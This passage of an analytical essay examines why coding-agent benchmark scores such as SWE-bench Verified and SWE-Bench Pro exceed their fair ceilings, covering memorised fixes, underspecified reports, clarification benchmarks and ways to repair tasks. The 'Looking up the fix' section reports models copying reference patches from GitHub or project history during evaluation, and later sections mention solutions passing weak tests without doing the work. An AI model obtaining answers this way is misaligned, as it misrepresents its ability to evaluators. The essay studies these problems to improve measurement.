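Scores from other sources are below the ceiling. The highest on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard is 61.5%. Differences in scaffolds and step limits between evaluations can have a large effect on scores. On the same page, GPT-5 scores 23.3% in the original results and 41.8% in the current ranking. Only the scores above the ceiling need explaining, and a model could have exceeded it in several ways.

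#### Memory

The Django task django-14725 shows how a model's memory can make up for a missing requirement. GPT-5.2 recalled the edit_only parameter, which the task didn't mention. OpenAI found that the model wrote that the parameter might have appeared in Django 4.1 or 4.2 and that the code it had been given might be older. It decided to add the parameter because the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI traced this information to Django's release notes.

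An equally capable model that had never read those notes could satisfy the reporter and still fail. Memory is less of an advantage when the report is complete, because a good programmer can work out the same result, but it may be the only reliable way to supply something the report leaves out. Contamination therefore helps a model more on underspecified tasks than on sound ones.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82 defective tasks, its g was about 38%, and these tasks added 6.2 points to its score. The best score on the benchmark had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months. The scores of two equally skilled models could differ by as much as that improvement if only one of them remembered the projects.

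To find out how common such memorization is, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the description, fix and tests for each task and up to 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorized. In the strongest cases, a separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answers. All three models could reproduce the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini produced both from a task's identifier alone, including the changed line numbers.

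These results show that the models have seen some of the answers, but not how often they use them in ordinary attempts, when they aren't prompted to recall them. The same probing of SWE-Bench Pro found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete fix word for word. However, Ganhotra points out that developers have since acknowledged evidence that models have memorised some SWE-Bench Pro tasks, in the launch notes for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

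#### Looking up the fix

A model can pass a task without remembering the fix if it can find the fix during the test. According to The Decoder, the firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the answer from a project's saved history.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports the same problem when agents had internet access. One frontier model copied the reference patch from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those with the site blocked. The loss of 114 tasks is three or four times the minimum surplus of 26 to 36. If the system that scored 80.3% could look up fixes in this way, copying alone would be enough to put its score above the ceiling.

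#### Guesses

Some missing details are easy to guess. If a test accepts only one of two sensible values, about half of random guesses will pass, and models often make the same choices as the developers who wrote the test. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks in their validation set where both judges flagged an arbitrary requirement, such as a fixed order for a list, but nearly all the top submissions passed.

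Other details are much harder to guess. In django-16667, a date-selection tool crashes when it receives a very large number, and the reporter asks only that it not crash. The test requires the tool to return the exact text "0-0-0". A developer could just as reasonably return the numbers the user typed, as the tool already does for other invalid dates.

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured how missing names affect failure rates on SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of longer chains of work. Groups of code whose tests needed an unstated name or file path that couldn't be inferred failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups without that problem. In 126 of 128 trials, hiding a single such name from the reference solution stopped the tests from compiling, so a solution with even one wrong name usually fails. Agents that passed must have remembered or guessed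 the developers' names, and Ding's data can't show which.

Aggarwal and Hu suggest a way to tell whether models inferred a missing detail or memorized it. A researcher could ask models for the detail with only the report, then again with the code, and compare models released before and after the fix became public. If models can supply the detail only when they have the code, they probably inferred it. If they can supply it from the report alone, but only when they were trained after the fix appeared, they probably memorized it.

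#### Mistaken labels

Some of the tasks judged unfair may be fair. Wrong labels alone could explain the surplus on SWE-Bench Pro only if at least 26 of the agents' 170 labels (15%) or 36 of the engineers' 180 (20%) were mistaken. Even those error rates would be enough only if the model solved every fair task.

Errors on this scale are possible. During the work on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, engineers checked 200 tasks that a separate audit had flagged and rejected the flags on 45 of them. But more than half of the rejected flags were for descriptions that supposedly gave away the solution, which is irrelevant to the ceiling. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, the audit that backs its verdicts by running code, found that tests wrongly rejected a valid fix in 1,091 tasks from SWE-Gym. Both families of models that made the judgments upheld 963 of these verdicts and only one family upheld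 the other 128, so about 12% are open to dispute even though running the code showed that a particular fix failed the tests.

Mistaken labels probably account for part of the surplus on SWE-Bench Pro, and copying could account for all of it. The evidence for memory is stronger on SWE-bench Verified, because GPT-5.2's reasoning shows the model relying on memory in one task. Nobody outside OpenAI can determine how much each explanation contributes without labels for each task and a record of each attempt.

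### What an audit of failures misses

OpenAI's audit of Verified covered only tasks that o3 often failed, and Brand and Denain read only tasks that every leading system had failed. This approach efficiently finds tests that reject correct work, but it finds few that accept wrong work, because models tend to pass those. It also misses strict tests that a model has passed from memory, so the 16.4% figure is a minimum for the share of defective tasks.

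Audits of randomly chosen tasks give different results. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which appeared the day after OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, reports a check of 100 random tasks with help from Claude. The most common problem was tests that checked too little. In one task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. In another task, a correct solution fails because the tests require 3 to fail the condition "is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4".

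On SWE-bench Verified, incorrect patches that pass may affect scores more than correct patches that fail. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project whose stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions. For systems that average 74.7%, this would lower the average by about 15 points, while loosening the strict tests would raise it by at most 9. Even with all 9 points restored, the corrected average would be around 69%. This estimate is rough because the two studies may have used different submissions, and new tests can also be too strict. Brand and Denain warn that tests which only the reference patch can pass may make a task impossible.

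Another approach is to judge the models' solutions instead of the tasks. Datacurve, the maker of a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, drew 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and had ten model configurations attempt each of them three times. A language model then decided whether each solution was right. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the hidden tests had rejected 24% of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. If t is the share of tasks that a model truly solves, these rates give

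observed score = 0.76t + 0.085(1 − t)

A score of 61.5%, the best on Scale's leaderboard, would then correspond to a true solve rate of about 79%. Even a perfect model would score only 76%, which is very close to the ceilings from OpenAI's audit. The agreement may be partly luck, since 30 tasks is a small sample, and Datacurve had a commercial interest in the result. One system scored 80.3%, which is above the formula's 76% maximum, so these error rates can't hold for that system.

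An evaluator who wants to correct a score should check a random sample of passes as well as failures. Suppose a model scores 80%, and the check finds that 40% of its failures were really correct and 10% of its passes were really wrong. Correcting the failures adds 8 points and correcting the passes removes 8, so the published score was right. Checking only the failures would have raised it to 88%.

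## Testing the effect of missing information, and deciding when vague reports belong in a benchmark

Audits compare results on tasks with good and bad reports, but those tasks may also differ in difficulty. An experiment can avoid this problem by changing only a task's report and keeping its code and hidden tests. In three such experiments from 2025 and 2026, models solved fewer tasks when information was missing. How many fewer depended heavily on what the researchers removed.

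### Ambig-SWE

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and used GPT-4o to replace each report with a summary that conveyed the general problem but gave too little detail for a coding agent to solve it. A typical summary kept about 16% of the original's words and 3% of the specific things it named. It then tested models under three conditions.

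- Full report: the model gets the original report and the developers' discussion of it, and can't ask questions.
- Vague report: the model gets only the summary, and can't ask questions.
- Vague report with questions: the model gets the summary and has to question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, up to three times. This user has the original report, the discussion and a list of the files to change. If the answer isn't there, it replies that it doesn't have the information.

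Every model did significantly better with questions than without them, by up to 74% in relative terms (equivalent to a rise from 23% to 40%), but significantly worse than with the full report. The table shows approximate solve rates, calculated from the paper's separate results for tasks where the model did and didn't ask which files to change. Exact figures are available for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5.

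| Model | Solve rate with questions | As a share of its full-report rate | Best accuracy at noticing vague reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 62% | 89% | 89% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | about 55% | – | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.6% | up to 80% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 26.8% | up to 80% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | about 7% | 59% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 5% | 54% | 52% |

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also give much lower rates for the two strongest models, 41.8% for Sonnet 4 and 46% for Qwen 3 Coder. The Sonnet 4 figure is hard to believe, because if it were 89% of the model's rate with full reports, that rate would be only 47%, below the minimum of 49.5% implied for the older Sonnet 3.5.

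The comparison between conditions is imperfect because the full-report condition includes a discussion that models don't see in an ordinary evaluation. The original report's text therefore accounts for only part of that condition's advantage. The simulated user can also name the files to change, which many reporters couldn't do. Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of the tasks where it obtained this information and 37.9% of the others, though the tasks may have differed in other ways.

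The last column of the table comes from a separate test. Each model received either an original report or a summary, at random, and could ask questions. The researchers counted a question about a summary as correct and a question about an original report as a false alarm, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They tried three instructions, each encouraging questions more strongly than the last. Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the summaries with the mildest instruction and 18% with the strongest, where it also raised false alarms on 3% of the originals. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question with any of the instructions, while Llama, when strongly encouraged, asked about nearly every report of either kind.

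The gaps should have been fairly easy to notice because the summaries were so bare. The researchers found that naturally vague reports contain more code, error messages and links than these summaries. A report like the one for sympy-18199, which looks complete but covers only one of three issues, would be much harder to recognise as incomplete. Some of the questions counted as false alarms may also have been good ones. A model that asked what to call the new function in pylint-4551 would have lost credit, because the test treats every original report as complete.

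### Requests that developers actually typed

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) based its rewrites on real requests to coding agents. The team took the first message of each session in SWE-chat, a public collection of recorded sessions, and kept 718 in which developers described a bug or a wanted feature in their own words. Of these, 88% contained only a statement of the problem, sometimes with incidental details such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the reports in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro were that sparse.

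The researchers then used GPT-5.4 to sort the sentences of each benchmark report by the kind of information they contained, and to rewrite them in a casual style. This let them produce versions of a report with any combination of parts. They had 381 suitable tasks, 192 of them bug fixes and 189 feature requests, and ran seven models on each task three times.

With realistic requests, solve rates fell by 6.4 percentage points on average. The best of the seven models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, dropped from 53.9% to 45.9%, and the smallest drop was 4.0 points. Solve rates fell more for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for feature requests (3.7 points), probably because anyone who asks for a feature has to say what they want. The ranking also changed, with Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro moving from fourth place to second.

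Kim and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of 2026, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which might infer more from the code. Their selection of tasks may also exaggerate the loss, because they needed reports that contained every kind of information they wanted to remove, and an ordinary benchmark report contains less. About a quarter of the bug reports in the two benchmarks never stated the desired behaviour.

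The 88% figure covers only what developers type, and agents receive other text too. Kim and colleagues started with 1,589 messages and discarded 871, mostly because software had written or added the text. The discarded messages included 523 plans drafted by Claude Code. A developer who has an agent draft a plan and then submits it is giving fairly detailed instructions without having written them. The study also looked only at first messages, so it missed any details that developers added later in a session.

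### Which parts of a report matter

Kim and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured the effect on four of their models.

| Kind of information | In real requests | In benchmark reports | Average change in solve rate when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% | −8.0 points |
| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% | −0.8 points |
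| Bug fixes: software versions and environment | 3.3% | 25.9% | +0.7 points |
| Bug fixes: other details | 26.9% | 47.8% | −1.8 points |
| Feature requests: reason for wanting the feature | 8.9% | 96.1% | −3.4 points |

Desired behaviour was the only item whose removal significantly hurt all four models. Changing the style of a report while keeping its content had no consistent effect. Qureshi and Jiang found much the same when they reworded Defects4J reports. GPT-4o's success rate at writing bug-reproducing tests barely changed, from 36.5% to 35.5%, although the weaker StarCoder's fell from 24.1% to 21.1%.

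Another experiment appears to contradict the idea that desired behaviour is important. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used GPT-5 to remove one to three kinds of information from SWE-bench Verified reports. On 700 of these altered reports, the success rate of Seed OSS 36B, an open model from ByteDance, fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

They estimated how important each kind of information was with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs. The method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages the result over every possible order. Information about the error had the highest value, 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098. Expected behaviour scored only 0.057. The margins of error overlap, so this ranking is tentative.

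The two results can be reconciled because RealSWE never measured the effect of losing error messages. It treats them as part of the problem statement, which every version of a report keeps. A model may need the error message to find the fault and the desired behaviour to know how to fix it. This would also help explain why the loss was 20 points in one experiment and about 6 in the other.

The evidence from Defects4J is weaker. Qureshi and Jiang labelled the parts of each report by hand and found that 63.8% of reports named a method that the developers later changed, 46.9% contained test code and 10.9% included a stack trace (a list of the function calls that led to an error). They then trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to predict from these labels whether a model would reproduce the bug. Test code, method names and stack traces were better predictors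 than prose descriptions.

This is a correlation, and the bugs themselves could explain it. A reporter who can supply a failing test has usually isolated the fault already, and bugs that are easy to isolate may be easy for models too. The comparison also understates the importance of prose, because about 93% of the reports contain a prose description. Its presence can hardly distinguish successes from failures, even if every model depends on it. Test code in a report also helps a model that has to write a test more than one that has to write a fix, since the model writing a test may only need to adapt that code.

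The models in that study, StarCoder and GPT-4o, are old by 2026 standards. Current agents can search a project and run its code, so they may depend less on being told which method is at fault. These abilities could also explain why steps to reproduce a bug made so little difference in RealSWE, although developers in a survey cited by Qureshi and Jiang ranked those steps as the most useful part of a report.

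### The argument over realism

Kim and colleagues conclude that leaderboard scores are optimistic estimates of how well models will handle short requests. If most real requests are vague, a benchmark that removes vague tasks measures only the easier part of the job. The research organisation METR (2026) makes the broader point that benchmarks are "clean and verifiable in ways the real world is not", though its study examined whether maintainers would accept a model's code, not how clearly the requests were written.

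Vague requests cause problems in an ordinary benchmark because of its hidden tests. When the tests accept only one of several sensible readings, a model that guesses may fail however well it programs, and one that notices the ambiguity and stops to ask will fail because nobody answers. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, object that existing benchmarks give a model that guesses correctly by luck the same score as one that would have asked.

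RealSWE has this weakness too, because it shortens the requests but keeps the original tests. Some of the solutions that failed after the description of the desired behaviour was removed may have been good answers to the shorter request. Kim and colleagues don't report how many. Reviewers could find out by reading the short request and the failed solutions, without the original report, and judging whether each solution does what the user wanted.

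A short request isn't necessarily vague. One of the RealSWE requests, for django-13809, only asks for a `skip-checks` option on the `runserver` command. It names both the option and the command, and a developer can see from the project how other options work. But in scikit-learn-14520, the task about the ignored "copy" setting, a developer couldn't tell from the code that the maintainers wanted a deprecation warning with particular wording.

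I think the django-13809 request belongs in an ordinary benchmark, and that realistic requests like it should probably be more common there. The scikit-learn task doesn't belong there in its present form, because a model that passes it has either guessed or remembered the maintainers' decision. Neither shows much about how the model would handle a vague request about a project it has never seen. Guessing what people usually want takes some skill, but a benchmark can measure that skill only where the expected answer follows from common practice.

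Leaving out the scikit-learn task narrows what the score covers. The remaining tasks measure how well a model carries out requests it can understand. Testing how it handles unclear requests requires a benchmark designed for that purpose.

### Letting the model ask

If a benchmark lets a model ask questions, whoever answers them needs the relevant information. The simulated user in Ambig-SWE has the original report and the developers' discussion, so it can restore what GPT-4o removed. It couldn't always help with a naturally vague report, because the reporter may never have known what the maintainers would decide. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues avoided such reports because they have no verified complete version for comparison. The scikit-learn task could fairly test a model's use of questions only if a benchmark builder wrote down the maintainers' decision, including every detail the hidden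 test checks, and gave it to the simulated user.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues also measured how much asking questions could make up for missing information. They used 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks with shortened reports and gave the same coding agent answers to questions written by different models.

| Who wrote the questions | Average number of questions | Tasks solved |
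|---|---|---|
| Nobody (short report only) | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI, a small model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody (full report) | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI's questions recovered 14.4 of the 19.2 points lost when the reports were shortened, or 75%. GPT-5's questions recovered 69%. The researchers give CLARITI's recovery as 88% because they divide its score by the full-report score (36.8 / 41.6), but by that measure an agent that asked nothing would already recover 54%. Only about 37% of either model's questions had an answer in the full report, so both models could have asked better questions. Asking more questions didn't reliably help.

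The timing of questions also matters. In HiL-Bench, a benchmark from Scale AI, agents discover gaps in the task information as they explore. When Claude Opus 4.6 could explore the databases in the benchmark's database tasks, its questions covered 61% of the gaps, compared with 11% when it had only the task description. An agent that must ask all its questions before it starts may not yet know what information it needs.

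*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks in which a model builds new software from an incomplete request. The tasks are based on jobs from the freelance website Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The model can inspect the supplied files first, but it must ask a simulated client all its questions before it starts building. Clients on such projects may not be available throughout the work. In the real conversations where requirements came out after the initial request, an average of 69% of those requirements appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. A second model checks the simulated client's replies before the model being tested sees them.

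### Accepting more than one reading

A benchmark without a simulated user could instead accept any sensible reading of the request. For the scikit-learn task, the benchmark's builders might write one test for whether the setting now works, another for whether it has been removed, and a third that accepts any clear warning. A solution would pass if it satisfied one of these tests and broke nothing else.

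Accepting any of several reasonable readings would be fairer than requiring the maintainers' exact wording, but the benchmark's builders would have to think of those readings in advance. They would also need to check that each test passes with a working solution and fails on the old code. A human or a language model would have to judge solutions that only change the documentation. The approach suits a request with two or three plausible readings much better than an open-ended one.

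SWE-Clar's tests run the finished program and check its behaviour, so the model can organise the code as it likes. They would not include a test like the one for pylint-4551, which depends on the name of an internal function. Li and colleagues still hold the program to one set of client requirements, but this is fair because the model has a chance to find out what those requirements are, including how the tests will start the program and what output it must produce.

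### Scoring the questions separately

A solve rate doesn't show whether a model failed because it misunderstood the request or because it wrote bad code. HiL-Bench therefore scores the questions as well. Its builders took tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and a database benchmark called BIRD, and put between three and five gaps into each. A gap can be a missing detail, an ambiguous instruction or a contradiction. When a question addresses one of the gaps, the model gets a stored answer. Otherwise it gets the reply "irrelevant question". The score combines precision (the share of questions that address a gap) with recall (the share of gaps that the model asks about):

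Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, and its score is 14.5%. A model therefore can't score well by asking about everything.

The four models tested solved between 67% and 85% of the software tasks within three attempts when they had complete information. When they had to ask for what was missing, the best result was 9.4%. The drop is partly due to the task design, which requires a model to resolve every gap to pass. If a model has a 35% chance of finding each gap, and these chances are independent, it will find all the gaps in a four-gap task about 1.5% of the time. At 80%, it would find all four 41% of the time. The builders also kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking, so the results don't show how often ordinary requests would cause such failures.

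The two scores can rank models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most software tasks but had the lowest Ask-F1, 29.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest Ask-F1, 41.1%, but solved only 5.3% of the tasks. The two models found similar shares of the gaps, but Opus asked many more irrelevant questions. A user might prefer either model, depending on how much they mind interruptions.

SWE-Clar tests understanding more directly. After the conversation with the client, one copy of the model builds the software while a separate copy answers questions about what the client wants, so the questions can't give the builder hints. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the questions but delivered working software for only 67% of the tasks, the best result among nine models. Models that scored higher on the questions also tended to build working software more often (a correlation of 0.89), though stronger models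 would probably do better at both in any case. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to existing projects, attributing each failure to one of the three stages in its title.

A benchmark that tests whether models ask for missing information should also include complete requests, as the Ambig-SWE detection test does. Every HiL-Bench task has at least three gaps, so a model that treats every request as incomplete will always be right. Including complete requests would lower that model's score.

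## Removing, rewriting or replacing defective tasks

Shared or underspecified reports are easiest to deal with before they become tasks. A benchmark builder who is still collecting pull requests can exclude awkward cases with a simple rule about how pull requests link to issue reports. Once the tasks exist, the builder can reorganise them, delete them, rewrite their descriptions or tests, or write new tasks.

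### Rules about links

GHRB, Kang and colleagues' set of recent Java bugs, excludes pull requests tied to several issues. Al Awad and Ivanov (2026), in *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization*, used a stricter rule for IssueLoc-Bench, which tests whether a model can name the files that need changing. They kept a merged pull request only if GitHub linked it to exactly one issue and it contained exactly one commit. This makes it clear which problem the change solves and which version of the code contains the answer.

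A one-issue rule would have excluded sympy-18199, whose pull request fixed three issues while its description covered only one. But neither rule, as described, prevents shared reports, because both count only the issues per pull request. If two pull requests each fix half of issue 24, both get in because each has one issue. To exclude shared reports, a builder also has to count how many accepted pull requests cite each issue.

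These rules exclude some good pull requests. A pull request that closes a bug report and two duplicates cites three issues but solves one problem, so it makes sense to keep it and treat the three issues as one report. The one-commit rule excludes many pull requests that their authors revised after review, since each revision usually adds a commit. A benchmark graded by tests doesn't need that rule, because it can treat the whole pull request as one change, as SWE-bench does.

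It is hard to say how many tasks a one-issue rule removes. Kang and colleagues removed 81% of GHRB's candidates by dropping unmerged and multi-issue pull requests, but they don't give separate figures for the two. Requiring any linked issue at all excludes most pull requests. Badertdinov and colleagues found 8.6 million pull requests with tests when collecting tasks for SWE-rebench V2, but only about 806,000 (9%) had a linked issue.

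### Report groups that are already in a benchmark

If a benchmark contains both LANG-607 fixes, the first for the containsAny functions and the second for the library's text functions in general, the builder has four options.

| Option | Tasks left from a pair | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one task | 1 | Quick, and needs no new text | Loses a real bug |
| Merge the tasks | 1 | The tests cover all the reported work | Needs new code and test runs, and makes a harder task |
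| Write separate descriptions | 2 | The model knows which bug to fix | Takes an expert's time, and may give away the fix |
| Weight the results | 2 | Works on scores already published | Leaves the misleading description in place |

If the builder keeps only one of two duplicate tasks, the earlier one is usually the better choice, because its starting code still contains everything the reporter described. The builder should settle on this rule before looking at any model's results, because it would otherwise be easy to keep whichever task gives the more convenient score.

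To merge the tasks, the builder starts from the code before the first fix and combines the two reference patches and their tests. Other developers may have changed the same files between the fixes, so the builder has to check that the combined tests fail on the old code and pass with the combined patch. Merging suits a report whose two halves were fixed separately, but not LANG-607 if the second fix goes beyond the complaint, because the merged task would test functions that the report never mentions. Merged tasks are also harder. A model with a 60% chance of fixing each half would fix both only 36% of the time if the two outcomes were independent.

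If each task had its own description, the one for the second LANG-607 task could list the other functions that still mishandle supplementary characters. Only this option keeps both bugs and makes clear which one the model should fix. The two tasks still concern the same kind of mistake, so they should keep their group label for calculating clustered standard errors.

Weighting, which averages the results within each group, corrects the repeated counting but not the wrong-target problem, so it is best for a published benchmark whose old results people still want to compare. For a new benchmark, I would write separate descriptions when the second bug is easy to describe and otherwise keep only the earlier task.

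If the benchmark has a training set and a test set, all the tasks in a group belong in the same set. Al Awad and Ivanov assign each repository entirely to one set, which keeps groups together without anyone having to identify them.

### Filtering, and what it does to the mix of tasks

The simplest way to deal with an underspecified report is to delete its task. When the SWE-rebench V2 panel removed a fifth of the tasks this way, the dataset lost 305 of its 4,006 projects.

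For *SWE-BENCH-JAVA* (Zan, Huang and colleagues, 2024), ten Java developers reviewed 137 tasks by hand and filtered them using OpenAI's scale and cut-off. This left 91 tasks, 49 of them from a single project, jackson-databind. At a solve rate of 50%, the smaller set raises the standard error of that rate from 4.3 to 5.2 percentage points.

Zan and colleagues began with 1,979 candidates, could compile only 308, and found suitable tests for 137. The benchmark is therefore small mainly because most candidates did not compile, not because of the review. A builder who wants more tasks may gain more by getting old projects to compile than by accepting weaker reports.

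Deleting tasks can also change what a benchmark measures. Complicated tasks often have messy reports, so a filter for clear reports may remove more hard tasks than easy ones. For example, a model that solves 80% of 100 easy tasks and 40% of 100 hard ones scores 60%. If a filter removes 20 easy tasks and 50 hard ones at random within each type, the model would solve about 84 of the remaining 130 and score about 64.6%, although it is no better at either type.

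Some evidence suggests that construction rules have effects of this kind. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compared the reference patches of 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks. They measured how widely each patch spread across a project, how much code it added relative to what it removed, and how central the affected code was. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three measures. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differed on all three, even though both consist mostly of bug fixes. The six agents they tested tended to solve tasks whose patches were less spread out and changed less central code, so a filter that favours such tasks will tend to raise scores.

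An alternative is to keep the doubtful tasks and label them. Badertdinov and colleagues had a language model label SWE-rebench V2 tasks for problems such as unstated names and dependence on outside web pages. They compared labelled and unlabelled tasks with similar languages and patch sizes. Within three attempts, five models solved between 26% and 34% of the unlabelled tasks but only 4% to 8% of the labelled ones.

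The labels clearly identify tasks that models fail, but the models may fail them for reasons other than unfairness. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions after studying failed attempts, and a task can be difficult for reasons that the size of its patch doesn't show. If the tasks are labelled rather than removed, other researchers can test whether unfairness explains the failures.

A builder who deletes tasks should compare them with the remaining ones by project, type of work, number of files changed and estimated time. In the example above, giving easy and hard tasks equal weight again would restore the score of 60%. If almost all tasks of one type have been deleted, it is better to repair some of them.

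### Adding requirements to a report

SWE-Bench Pro repairs reports on a large scale. Scale Labs started from pairs of consecutive commits, and people then wrote a description of up to three parts for each task.

1. The problem statement explains why the change is needed. The writers draw on the issue, the pull request and the commit messages, and follow the project's usual template for issues.
2. The requirements list behaviour that the tests check. If a test looks for an exact error message, for example, a requirement gives that message.
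3. The interface gives the names, inputs and file locations of any new or changed functions and classes that the tests use. Tasks that don't need one leave it out.

Reviewers also read the fail-to-pass tests and dropped any that were irrelevant to the description or too broad. If no tests remained, they dropped the task.

One example comes from Open Library, a website that catalogues books. The task in the problem statement is to add Google Books as a backup source of book details. Under the requirements, the program must also log a warning and skip the book if Google returns more than one match, and a new function must be named `stage_from_google_books`. Without these requirements, a developer might well have handled multiple matches differently and would almost certainly have chosen another name.

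To measure the effect of these additions, Scale Labs ran two models on the tasks with and without them.

| Model | With requirements and interface | Problem statement only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

Both models lost about two thirds of their successes. The difference between them also shrank from 3.2 points to 0.2, so the shorter descriptions made the benchmark much worse at distinguishing them. Scale Labs writes elsewhere in the paper that agents should be able to solve a task from the problem statement alone, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

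Scale Labs attributes the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. That is probably a large part of it, but the additions also make the work easier, since a model can use a list of functions and files to decide where to start and how to divide the job. The experiment can't separate the two effects. Someone could do so by reading the failed solutions from the shorter condition and counting how many satisfied the problem statement.

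Detailed requirements also narrow what the benchmark measures. Scale Labs acknowledges that its scores reflect how well a model carries out a detailed request, not how well it resolves ambiguity. OpenAI's audit found that some tasks were still unfair even with the added requirements.

Part of the work can be automated. For SWE-rebench V2, a language model lists the functions and classes that the tests use, with their inputs and a short description. A list like this would have been enough to repair pylint-4551, whose tests import a function that the report doesn't name.

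### When a description gives away the fix

More detailed descriptions are more likely to contain the solution. Researchers call this solution leakage, and it also occurs in original reports because users sometimes propose a fix.

Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, looked for leaked solutions in 251 SWE-bench tasks that GPT-4 had solved using the SWE-agent scaffold. Three of the researchers independently read each issue and compared the model's solution with the reference patch. In 82 cases (32.7%), the issue report or the comments below it gave the solution. The report for sympy-16669 included the exact code change. The share was nearly the same among the tasks that this system solved in SWE-bench Lite (18 of 54) and SWE-bench Verified (37 of 112).

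Probably less than a third of all SWE-bench tasks leak the answer, because tasks with the answer in the text are easier and should be more common among GPT-4's successes. The 82 cases are 3.6% of the full benchmark, though some of the tasks that GPT-4 failed may leak too. The count also includes answers found in comments, which many evaluations don't give to the model.

The paper's best-known result is that GPT-4's solve rate falls from 12.47% to 3.97% when leaked solutions and those that passed only because of weak tests no longer count as successes. This drop overstates the effect of the defects. The higher figure comes from 286 recorded successes, but the study left out 35 of them because their logs didn't show that every test had passed. The lower figure also counts every leaked task as a failure, although GPT-4 might have solved some of them without the hint.

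Leakage is a particular risk when a language model writes the description from the finished fix. Badertdinov and colleagues did this for over 120,000 pull requests that had no issue report, and they offer the resulting tasks as lower-confidence training material. To check the method, they generated descriptions for 509 pull requests from SWE-Bench Pro and had a language model compare them with the human-written versions. The model flagged 117 (23.0%) as revealing extra implementation details and 12 (2.4%) as giving away the solution. More would have counted as leaking in a comparison with ordinary issue reports, because the human-written versions already included requirements and interfaces.

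A requirement should describe what the program must do, and Scale Labs' rule is that it must not prescribe an implementation. In the Open Library task, "skip the book if there is more than one match" describes behaviour. Another requirement breaks the rule and gives part of the solution by specifying that the results be saved using `Batch.add_items`, an existing function in the project.

For each sentence added to a report, a benchmark builder can check whether a solution that ignored it would fail a hidden test. If no test depends on the sentence, the builder can remove it, since it doesn't make the grading fairer and may help the model. If a test does depend on it but the sentence concerns the program's internal design, the test probably needs changing instead.

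### Loosening the tests instead

The pylint-4551 tests could run pyreverse and check that its diagram shows the type hints, without importing any particular function. The scikit-learn-14520 test could accept any deprecation warning that mentions the "copy" setting, although the report would still have to include a request for a warning. Changes like these leave a user's report mostly unchanged and don't reveal the fix.

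The main risk of loosening a test is that it will accept wrong solutions, which happened with some tests when Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen tests for SWE-bench Verified. A builder can check for this by running the new test on the unpatched code, the reference patch, and earlier solutions that people have judged right or wrong. The test should reject the unpatched code and the wrong solutions, and accept the reference patch and the correct solutions.

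Deleting a test is quicker than rewriting it but can leave important behaviour unchecked. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a SWE-Bench Pro task from Navidrome, a music server, that requires album images to be recorded in the database. The only graded test checks whether the program finds an image file in a folder. One model's solution passed without creating the database column the images needed. Navidrome already had tests that fail on this solution, but the benchmark didn't run them.

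When a test checks details that the issue report omits, the builder should add the details users care about to the report and remove checks for the rest from the test. Some tasks need both changes. If neither change makes a task fair, the builder should delete the task.

### Writing new tasks

A benchmark builder who has deleted too many tasks can collect more from project histories, and language models have made this cheap. With *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026), a researcher describes the kind of task wanted, and AI agents find examples and set them up. Bouzenia and Pradel report an average of $0.79 and 36 minutes per task. Of the 198 tasks the system built, 180 met all their criteria, but they inspected 40 by hand and found faulty checking scripts in six. New tasks can also have the same defects as the old ones.

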